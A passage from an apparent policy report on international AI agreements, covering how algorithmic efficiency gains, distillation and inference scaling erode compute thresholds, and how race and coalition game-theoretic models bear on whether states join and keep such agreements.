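The plan would also permit larger training runs, up to 10²⁴ FLOP, if the authorities approve and monitor them. The largest of these would use only 100 times less compute than the capability requires, so efficiency gains would bring the capability within their reach sooner than for smaller runs.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run is enough | Source of the rate |
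|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 24 | 18 | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, learning algorithms only |
| 3× | 5.7 | 4.2 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| 6× | 3.5 | 2.6 | Ho and colleagues |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.0 | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess |
| 16× | 2.2 | 1.7 | Scher, median |
| 60× | 1.5 | 1.1 | Scher, weighted average |

The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, that gains found on large runs also work on small ones, and that research continues as before. It also assumes the newcomer has competent staff, good data, chips with enough memory, and a year to finish the run once the gap has closed. Finally, it assumes that 10²⁶ FLOP is the right starting point. If the dangerous capability lies beyond today's frontier and would require 10²⁸ FLOP with present methods, the wait grows from 5.7 years to almost ten if efficiency triples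 each year.

The plan requires approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips, the size the plan permits, could pass that threshold in about 18 days, long before it could train a dangerous model. The limit on cluster size therefore doesn't enforce the limit on training by itself.

### From cheaper training to more builders

Efficiency gains let more organisations reach a given capability. If the number of organisations able to afford a run of X FLOP is proportional to X⁻ᵃ, a g-fold fall in the compute needed for a capability multiplies the number that can reach it by gᵃ. With a at 0.5, ten organisations become 30 after two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 160 if it falls 16-fold a year. With a at 1, they become 90 or 2,560.

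These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of a, and the simple power law may not hold at all. The formula also counts organisations, but the number of states matters more for an agreement between governments, and ten new companies in California would not change that number.

The same formula gives the opposite result for the frontier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If everyone's budget stayed the same and a were 0.5, the number of organisations able to afford a frontier run would fall by more than half each year. The real effect is probably weaker, because budgets do grow and Ho notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Even so, the number of developers an agreement about the newest models has to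 cover could shrink each year, while the number able to build a fixed dangerous capability grows substantially.

### Should an agreement restrict research?

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold can't last unless governments also restrict research. Their first reason is the steady improvement in algorithmic efficiency described above. If efficiency triples each year, inspectors must watch for clusters a third the size of the previous year's to keep the same assurance, and after a few years they would be looking for ordinary consumer computers.

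The second reason is that progress can jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate from the 2024 paper that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A discovery like that could come with little warning. In the sixteen-chip example, with efficiency improving threefold a year, a 7.2-fold jump would shorten the wait from 5.7 years to 3.9. The transformer's gain may have been larger. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute to the same 2024 paper a 60-fold figure for switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design. Their own experiments imply a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and a jump that large would shorten the wait to 1.7 years.

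Scher and colleagues also worry that an entirely different approach to AI could need far less compute. A threshold chosen for today's methods would not work for such an approach.

They propose banning research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, though they admit they dislike the idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a method, and thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would require some restrictions.

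Barnett also acknowledges that such a ban could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that won't let inspectors into its military data centres probably won't open its classified research either, and its rivals can't easily tell whether it has any. Inspectors could in principle track chips by serial number and location, but a researcher could remember an idea and keep it secret until the agreement collapses.

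If Ho is right that data drives most of the progress, governments would also have to control how companies select, buy and generate training text, which looks much more like ordinary business than laboratory research does. A ban narrow enough to be popular might miss the main source of improvement. *AI 2040*, with its duty to publish, does not try to slow the spread of methods and relies instead on controlling the large data centres.

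Rules for human researchers would also matter less once AI systems could do the research. Tadepalli models this with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, roughly the position of a country under a hardware cap. AI progress speeds itself up without limit in 49% of his simulations, ranging from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model ignores researchers' need for compute to run training and experiments, which could prevent this acceleration. But if the model is even roughly right, and a government capped its chips but let AI systems work on algorithms, its threshold might fail much sooner than the table suggests.

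### Three replies

Efficiency helps the leaders too. A method that lets a newcomer match last year's model with a third of the compute also lets a leader build a better model with the full amount. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale even if training compute stood still, compared with the 0.55 points a year that leading models have gained overall. Efficiency gains can therefore help leaders stay ahead under an agreement that lets them keep advancing. Under a cap or a halt, the leaders have promised not to use this advantage, so anyone outside the agreement can catch up.

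Another reply is that some gains appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models, removing modern improvements one at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. With findings from other papers added, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while the 2024 paper implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. The difference seems to come from scale. As their target became harder, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9× to 29×, and they extrapolate that it becomes enormous in big training runs. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

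That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because "small" in these experiments means at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in under three minutes. In a year, the same chips can do slightly more than 10²³ FLOP, a scale at which the extrapolated gains are already large. Ho calculates that the gains there are 2.23-fold a year, so the sixteen-chip gap would close in almost eight years. He also warns that the result extrapolates the data across five orders of magnitude and leaves out post-training.

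A halt could also change the pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them, but adds that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs. Past gains favoured large scale partly because researchers expected ever larger machines. A treaty that ruled out those machines would give researchers a reason to improve what small runs can do, which is the work most dangerous to the treaty.

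Finally, the dangerous capabilities may always be the newest ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute drives most advances at the frontier, while better methods mainly make existing capabilities possible in smaller, cheaper models. Some of the know-how also stays inside companies, which slows its spread. If only a frontier-sized run can produce a dangerous system, watching the largest data centres is enough until somebody builds one. After that, better methods will reduce the compute needed to build another, and the table above gives a rough idea of how quickly. This argument therefore supports stopping before the first dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues propose, more than it supports being relaxed about efficiency gains.

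### Distillation and longer thinking

Developers can also stay under a training-compute threshold without any new discovery, by distilling a large model into a small one. Ho cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting includes only the compute used to train the small model, so the small model can fall far below a threshold that the large one exceeded.

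Distillation, however, needs a stronger model to act as the teacher. It lets many developers approach the best existing model but doesn't by itself take them past it. Under a halt, it would help more developers reach the capability ceiling but not exceed it. Scher's high estimates partly reflect distillation, so they apply to a capability that someone has already reached and probably overstate how quickly a newcomer could go beyond the frontier. Distillation also requires access to the teacher. A developer can refuse to serve a rival, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

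Compute used after training creates a different gap in the rules. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best, which is called inference scaling because inference means running a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer makes up the difference at inference. That would cut the sixteen-chip gap from 500-fold to fivefold, which would close in about 18 months if efficiency improves threefold a year. The hundredfold reduction is possible but has not been measured. Ho puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

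The legal thresholds that *Beyond Training* compares place no obligations on inference and do not deal well with small additions to existing models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further for a new purpose) typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. A newcomer could download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and run it for a long time on each problem, with almost no training of its own.

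How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnett notes that if dangerous results take a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Scher is less reassured because a single success is often cheap, and cites a study in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The need for heavy inference is a serious obstacle to replacing a research laboratory, which takes thousands of copies of a model working for months, but only a minor one for someone who needs a single recipe.

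*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference compute as well as training compute when judging what a model can do. A rule that counted both would reflect capability better but be harder to enforce. A training run happens once, in one place or a few, and its size is largely known in advance. Inference continues as long as anyone has a copy of the model, and a state that reports a training run honestly can't say how much inference compute every later user will use.

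## Race models: when restraint holds and what extra competitors change

Cheaper training and a growing stock of chips may give more states the ability to build frontier AI. Nobody can rerun an AI race with different numbers of competitors, so theorists study simplified models of one. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of choices at which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. Extra competitors raise the danger in most of these models, but not all, and in a repeated game they can make cooperation easier.

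### Teams that choose once

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known race model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety, because teams usually differ in capability by more than any of them can gain by dropping precautions.

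A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The number e, called enmity, is also the largest disaster risk a team would accept to win the race itself rather than let a rival win safely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival. That corresponds to an enmity of at least 0.1.

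How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of the n teams chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra disaster risk hurts the team only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, so each team has less to lose by cutting safety when there are more teams.

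If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take the largest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to Δ below the leader's level, s. Doing so is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops competing once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e.

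The table applies the formulas for total disaster risk, with enmity at 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in most cases. It lowers the risk when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The reduction is small, since the risk in that case was already low with two teams.

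Each team in this model chooses its safety level once and can't react to the others, so the model describes a race without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams or building trust to reduce enmity, but they don't model how either would happen.

### Unsafe habits that spread

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players who race in small groups and tend to imitate whoever has earned more instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others follow them until they see a rival skip them.

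A race takes W rounds. In each round the teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also wins a prize B. Safe teams pay a cost c every round and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed s, but a team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p. Each round, others may also discover that a team is unsafe, and that team then earns nothing for the round.

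When the race is short, the prize is worth far more, even averaged over all the rounds, than the market in any one round. Safe behaviour then spreads among N teams only if

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

If unsafe teams are 50% faster, teams choose safety only when the disaster risk exceeds 78% with two teams, 88% with three and 94% with five. Yet they would earn more as a group by all being safe once the risk exceeds 33%, however many teams there are. With two teams, everyone therefore ends up unsafe when the risk is between 33% and 78%, although everyone would do better if all were safe. With five teams, this range extends to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race.

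The chance of being caught hardly matters in a short race, because a team that is caught loses one round's earnings but the prize is unaffected. It matters a great deal in a long race. Suppose there are two teams, the market is worth 4 a round and safety costs 1. If nobody is ever caught, always-safe teams do better than unsafe ones only when the disaster risk exceeds 64%. If unsafe teams face a 50% chance of exposure each round, always-safe teams do better at any level of risk.

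Han and colleagues warn that regulation can also do harm, since at low levels of risk the players earn more when all of them are fast and unsafe. This conclusion is based only on the players' own earnings. An extension makes rivals share the losses from a disaster, but it still leaves out the public's losses. The exact thresholds also depend on a large population of players who imitate one another, an assumption that fits a few governments poorly. The finding that the harmful range widens as teams join is more useful, because it follows from a single unsafe team being able to take the prize.

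### Two firms that can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed of development, from zero to one, at every moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk grows with the distance past the threshold.

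A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time if the firms race.

| Hazard | Which behaviour is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

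Pacing means keeping level with the safety threshold. The lower limit on the hazard is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this limit, neither firm wants to pace. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. If the hazard is above this limit, the leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

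With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms sacrifice less growth by waiting for it. Between the limits, the firms are in a stag hunt, where both prefer to pace but neither can bring that about alone. A threat to race forever after any breach can support pacing in this range, but not below the lower limit, where the firms prefer to race.

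In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader stops at some point and waits. After that they move together. This outcome depends on what the follower does after catching up. In one example, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and expects the follower to race forever. Waiting for the follower and then racing again would earn the leader 0.340 times its initial profit, while racing at once would earn 0.345. This small difference is enough to make the leader race. If safety is too far behind, the leader races even against a follower who would have stopped.

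Fudenberg and Koh have companies in mind but think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, slowing down would make sense for the United States only if it expected China to stop after catching up. China would have no reason to slow down before then, so it would be hard to persuade American policymakers to accept these terms.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only after a lag L, a firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. One unit of time here is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 on future profits and a constant hazard, pacing survives a lag of about 0.6 units if the hazard is 0.9, but only about 0.09 if the hazard is 0.6. Pacing therefore survives less secrecy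 when the danger is smaller. If the hazard is above the upper limit, pacing survives any lag.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. In their model, a team can use the information only to decide how much to cut back on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can use it to respond to a breach, and that prospect discourages breaches. An agreement with any means of enforcement is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the information has to be accurate enough, since *Racing to Ruin* also finds that very noisy monitoring can sustain a race that continues until disaster.

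*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms and doesn't show what adding a third would do. The danger depends on whichever firm is furthest ahead, so a third firm that raced past the threshold would expose the other two even if they both paced. A leader would also have to believe that every follower would stop once it caught up. Both points suggest that a third firm would make pacing harder, but nobody has solved the three-firm version of the model.

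### How the size of the lead matters

A larger lead can make the leader more careful or less willing to stop, depending on what it would give up by holding back. In the public-information race above, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. The leader can take these precautions and still win. Extra teams reduce the average lead, which is µ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it halves when the number of teams goes from two to five.

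In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to let the follower catch up, and the larger its lead, the more it gives up. A government that is well ahead might therefore willingly spend a few months on safety testing but refuse a pause that would end its lead.

How long such a pause could last depends on how the follower makes progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that initially gets about four-fifths of its progress by picking up the leader's advances. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to pick up and needs 12 months to close the gap. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Deterring that follower from cheating on an agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the leader would have much less time to respond.

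The margin also shrinks during a pause if both countries keep adding chips. After two years, the follower in Gan's main example could catch up in under six months. There, voluntary cooperation is worth the cost of monitoring for about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. The five-year pause in *AI 2040* is longer than either period. These figures come from an illustrative scenario that assumes values for each country's gains and keeps the leader's response time fixed. They show how an agreement could weaken over time but do not predict when it would.

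### A repeated game with two kinds of benefit

Extra members don't always make cooperation harder. Suppose n states each decide every round whether to restrain their AI industries. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by c = 0.6 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by b = 0.4. A state that restrains alone loses 0.2, so no state would restrain in a single round. If the game continues indefinitely, the states can agree that everyone will race forever after any breach.

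When all of them restrain, each gains nb − c per round. A cheater saves the cost and still collects (n − 1)b from the others, but only for one round, and gets nothing afterwards. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. Cooperation holds if

(nb − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)b, or δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

If each state's restraint instead produces a total benefit of 1, which the n states share equally, then b = 1/n and the condition becomes δ ≥ (nc − 1)/(n − 1).

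| Number of states | Discount factor needed if each restrainer gives everyone 0.4 | Discount factor needed if a total benefit of 1 is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

In the first version, a cheater has more to lose as the group grows, because it forfeits a benefit from each member. In the second, as the group grows, each member's contribution shrinks and a state gains less from its own restraint.

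The thresholds are easier to judge as limits on how long cheating can go undetected. Suppose a round lasts as long as it takes the other states to discover a cheater, and governments value next year's payoffs 20% less than this year's. In the first version, cooperation can last if discovery takes no more than about three years with two states, or about 13 years with ten. In the second, the limits are about seven years with two states and under three with ten.

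The number of players may also affect the discount factor. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, argues that a small group of AI companies will value future dealings more because they are almost certain to meet again. Kapelko cites studies of diamond dealers and Maghribi traders, but doesn't test the claim on AI companies.

The threat of permanent punishment also deters less if cheating can end the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation between two states in the first version is worth 2 to each of them. A cheater collects 0.4 before the punishment starts, so a one-off prize of more than 1.6 would make cheating the better choice. A decisive military advantage would presumably be worth far more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of an AI race would necessarily get one. If they are right, the threat of punishment is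 more credible, but this affects a government's decision only if it shares their doubts.

### Which kind of benefit fits AI

Avoiding a catastrophe looks like the first kind of benefit, because one country's survival takes nothing away from another's. But the value of each state's restraint also depends on how much danger it removes. If every new builder adds more danger, restraint by any one of them is worth the same to everyone, as in the first version. If the same total danger is split among more builders, each can remove only a little of it, as in the second. The first case is less encouraging than it sounds, since the ten states find cooperation easier partly because a race among ten would be much worse.

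Neither version fits a weakest-link problem, in which a single racer is enough to cause disaster. In that case, a cheater immediately loses the benefit of restraint, so the threat of later punishment adds little deterrence.

Rivals can't all have commercial or military leadership. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models companies that share a danger but compete for a prize only one can win. Each company chooses how much of its compute to devote to making AI more capable. In the main version of the model, the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed, so extra companies affect the risk only by changing how hard everyone races.

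| Companies | Share of compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

With more rivals, each company bears a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. The figures for three companies are inputs, since Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and adjusted the value of arriving early until three companies chose to spend half their compute on research. The table is therefore evidence about the direction of the effect, but not about the actual probability of disaster.

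If each company instead adds its own risk, companies may slow down as more of them join, because each one's expected share of the prize shrinks. Total risk still rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one to five companies.

The number of companies also changes how rivals respond when one of them slows down. When the companies start from equal positions, the rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would keep without winning, where N is the number of companies. With two companies any prize is enough, but with three it must be worth more than 3 times that amount, and with five more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. One company's slowdown is therefore much less likely to spread in a larger group. A common rule avoids this problem. In the main version of the model, a rule setting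 the same pace for three companies would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, though the model assumes that everybody obeys it.

The danger of AI gives states a reason to cooperate that can survive in a larger group, while the prize gives them a reason to race that usually gets stronger as the group grows. Gan estimates that competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if the danger at full speed is 75%, or 44% if it is 25%. Both figures average the results of two calculation methods, which give 91% and 39% for the higher danger. Because the payoffs are invented and the range is so wide, these estimates can't settle how governments weigh the danger against the prize.

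All these models also fix the number of players at the start, so none shows what happens when a third state becomes able to race after two have restrained themselves for five years. If the first two treat the newcomer's racing as a breach, they restart the race they wanted to prevent. If they ignore it, the newcomer benefits from their restraint and may overtake them.

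## Coalition models: how many states join and stay

Each added state increases the number of possible deals between states. With n states, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and, counting both pairs and larger groups, 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible coalitions.

| States | Pairs | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 9 | 36 | 502 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |

The row for nine roughly matches the number of states that host frontier AI or supply the chips for it in late 2026. The number of pairs matters if states settle terms two at a time, and the number of possible coalitions matters because any group of states might prefer its own deal.

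The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought treaty-making was too complex to model, since fifty states could form a five-member treaty in over two million ways. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replies that a model doesn't have to examine every combination. In his model, one state drafts a text that lists the invited states and what each must do. If any of them rejects it, a randomly chosen state writes the next draft. The first draft always passes, because its author knows exactly what the others would accept. The United States and China know far less about each other, so real talks would take longer, but that would be true even if only two states were negotiating.

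With a single treaty, each state also only has to decide whether to be in or out. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models climate agreements among 15 regions, which could split into rival blocs in about a trillion ways. With only one treaty, there are 32,768 possible memberships. A permanent secretariat would simplify negotiations, just as a joint inspectorate simplifies checking.

The drawback of a single text is that it offers every state the same terms, including states that would have joined for less (Thompson and Verdier, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*). Separate deals can fit each state better, but they take more negotiating and can undercut one another. *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT / WTO* (Staiger 2004) finds that two principles of the world trading system, nondiscrimination and reciprocity, protect governments from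 deals that others make without them. An AI agreement built from separate deals on chip sales would need similar protection. Otherwise, a state that accepted inspections in return for chips might later see a rival get the same chips without inspections.

### Why a fourth state stays out

As the number of states grows, each may be less willing to join an agreement, even if negotiations don't become much more complicated. An agreement is self-enforcing if, with no higher authority to enforce it, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

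A simple version of the model shows why. N identical states each choose an amount of restraint, q. Every unit of restraint is worth b to every state, whoever supplies it. Supplying q costs (c/2)q², so each further unit costs more than the last. If Q is the total restraint of all states, a state's payoff is

bQ − (c/2)q².

An outsider considers only its own benefit, so it adds restraint until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals b. It therefore supplies b/c. The k members of the agreement maximise their joint payoff. A unit of restraint is worth kb to them together, so each supplies kb/c.

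To keep the numbers simple, set b and c to 1. Each outsider then supplies one unit and each member supplies k. A member's payoff is

k² + (N − k) − k²/2.

If it leaves, the other k − 1 members cut their restraint to k − 1 units each, and its payoff becomes

(k − 1)² + (N − k + 1) − 1/2.

Staying is at least as good as leaving only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which means k can be at most 3. The condition doesn't depend on N, so the limit is the same for five states as for a hundred.

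With ten states and an agreement among three, each member gets 11.5 and each outsider gets 15.5. A fourth state would get 14 by joining, so it stays out. If all ten joined, each would get 50, but any one could get 81.5 by leaving if the other nine stayed. The third member gains nothing by staying, so a small membership fee would reduce the agreement to two members.

| States | Total restraint with no agreement | With the largest stable agreement | With full cooperation |
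|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 |

The agreement adds six units of restraint whether there are three states or ten, though full cooperation would add 90 units with ten.

This supports part of the case for acting soon. Two or three states can cooperate fully while they are the only ones that matter, but ten can't. If seven more states gain the capability, an agreement among the first three still holds, because what each of them would gain or lose by leaving hasn't changed. But the agreement then covers a smaller share of the problem. The model may overstate how well an AI agreement would fare, since it assumes that outsiders merely fail to help. A new AI power that races adds to the danger, and might win a military or commercial lead that the members had given up.

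Other versions of the model are no more encouraging. According to *Stable International Environmental Agreements: Large Coalitions that Achieve Little* (2019), the limit falls to two members if each further unit of pollution does more harm than the last. Barrett also considers a coalition that acts before outsiders react. It can have more members, but it holds back some of its own effort so that outsiders will do more, and it achieves little.

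Larger coalitions are also possible if the cost of each further unit of restraint rises more and more slowly. A newcomer then joins because its entry leads every existing member to do much more. In one example with 100 countries, the stable coalition has 23 members, and the entry of the last one multiplies each member's effort by 130. Since no country can cut more than all of its emissions, the members' effort must start out tiny. Even with 23 members, each does less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of what would be best for the world. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) similarly finds, by a different route, that large coalitions become stable only when cutting pollution is so cheap that countries could get the same benefits by acting alone.

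Nordhaus allows several coalitions to exist at once. Ten identical countries then form five pairs, which together achieve twice as much as the ten would acting alone, but only a fifth of what full cooperation would. If countries differ in size, the largest pairs with the second largest, the third largest with the fourth, and so on. He suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China may be an example of such pairing.

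The threat to race forever after any breach can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but it may not hold a large agreement together either. Carrying it out would also hurt the punishers, so they might prefer to forgive the cheater. Barrett's second model excludes threats that members would want to abandon, and its results for large groups are just as unfavorable.

### Penalties on outsiders

In the simple model, a state gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving an agreement of k members, which is 1.5 for four members and 31.5 for ten. If each remaining member can impose a penalty p on the state that left, the total penalty is (k − 1)p, so the agreement holds if p is at least (k − 3)/2. That is 0.5 for four members and 3.5 for ten. A state gains more by leaving a larger agreement, but more members can then penalize it.

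In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, every member adopts a minimum carbon price and puts a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joins. In one example, where the carbon price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries are already members, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion a year with a 4% tariff. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff is enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation.

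The club's target carbon price can also be too high. At $100 a ton, some regions stay out even if the tariff is 10%. With a medium tariff, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50, because so many regions choose to pay the tariff instead. The few remaining members are too small a market for their tariff to hurt nonmembers much. A treaty that banned nearly all advanced AI training could likewise restrain less training than a milder cap that more states would join.

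For AI, the obvious penalty is refusing to sell chips. Nordhaus's tariffs are credible partly because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, whereas a supplier that refuses to sell chips loses revenue. The supplier may accept that loss to keep outsiders from using its chips to race. But the penalty doesn't work if outsiders can buy good chips elsewhere, so the club would need to include all the important suppliers. It would be weaker if China developed its own supply chain and sold chips to non-members.

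Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate against the tariff, but it is hard to imagine a large state not retaliating if it were denied chips. His model also covers only one period, a limitation of early work on such clubs that he addresses in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021). In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. An AI version might have separate agreements on incidents, testing and chip sales, each with only the members it needs.

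### Waiting for enough signatures

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) finds that agreements of many sizes can enter into force under such a clause, including one with every country. If the ten states in the simple model agree that the treaty takes effect only once all ten have ratified it, each state gets 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so each has good reason to ratify.

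If one state refuses to join, the other nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it, far more than the 9.5 they would get with no agreement, and the holdout would get 81.5. A state that expects the others to go ahead will therefore hold out. The clause works only if the nine can commit to giving up an agreement that would benefit all of them.

A treaty game that Barrett published in 2016 shows that a lower threshold can solve this problem. In the version taught at Ruhr University Bochum (2021), each state chooses whether to restrain itself. Suppose that a state's restraint lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 0.3. If three states restrain themselves, each gains 0.9 but loses 1, so they have no reason to do it. If four do, each gains 1.2 and loses 1, for a net gain of 0.2. If the treaty needs four members, the other three can credibly threaten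 to stop if one leaves, because stopping would then be in their interest. A fifth state still has no reason to join. With ten states, the four members gain 0.2 each and the six outsiders gain 1.2 each.

An AI treaty could set its threshold by computing power instead of the number of states. Based on Epoch AI's 2025 list of AI supercomputers, a treaty that required 90% of the world's capacity would need only the United States and China. That list omits most chips, though, so the parties would first have to agree on a better count.

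### Payments and unequal states

Members could pay others to join, but this doesn't work well if all states are alike. In the ten-state example, a fourth member would lose 1.5 by joining the first three, while each of the three would gain 2.5. They could cover its loss by paying 0.5 each. But each of the three would then get 13.5, less than the 15.5 it could get by leaving.

States with different interests have more to trade. Suppose three members worry about AI and a fourth state sees no danger in it. The fourth state doesn't value the others' restraint, so it can't gain by free-riding, but it may restrain itself if paid. Three units of restraint would cost it 4.5 and be worth 9 to the three members together. Any payment between those amounts would make everyone better off.

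Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008), in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, study countries that differ in how much pollution harms them or how much it costs them to cut it. These differences have little effect on cooperation unless side payments are possible, in which case cooperation increases with the size of the differences. If governments used side payments in an AI agreement, states that fear a catastrophe might pretend not to in order to be paid.

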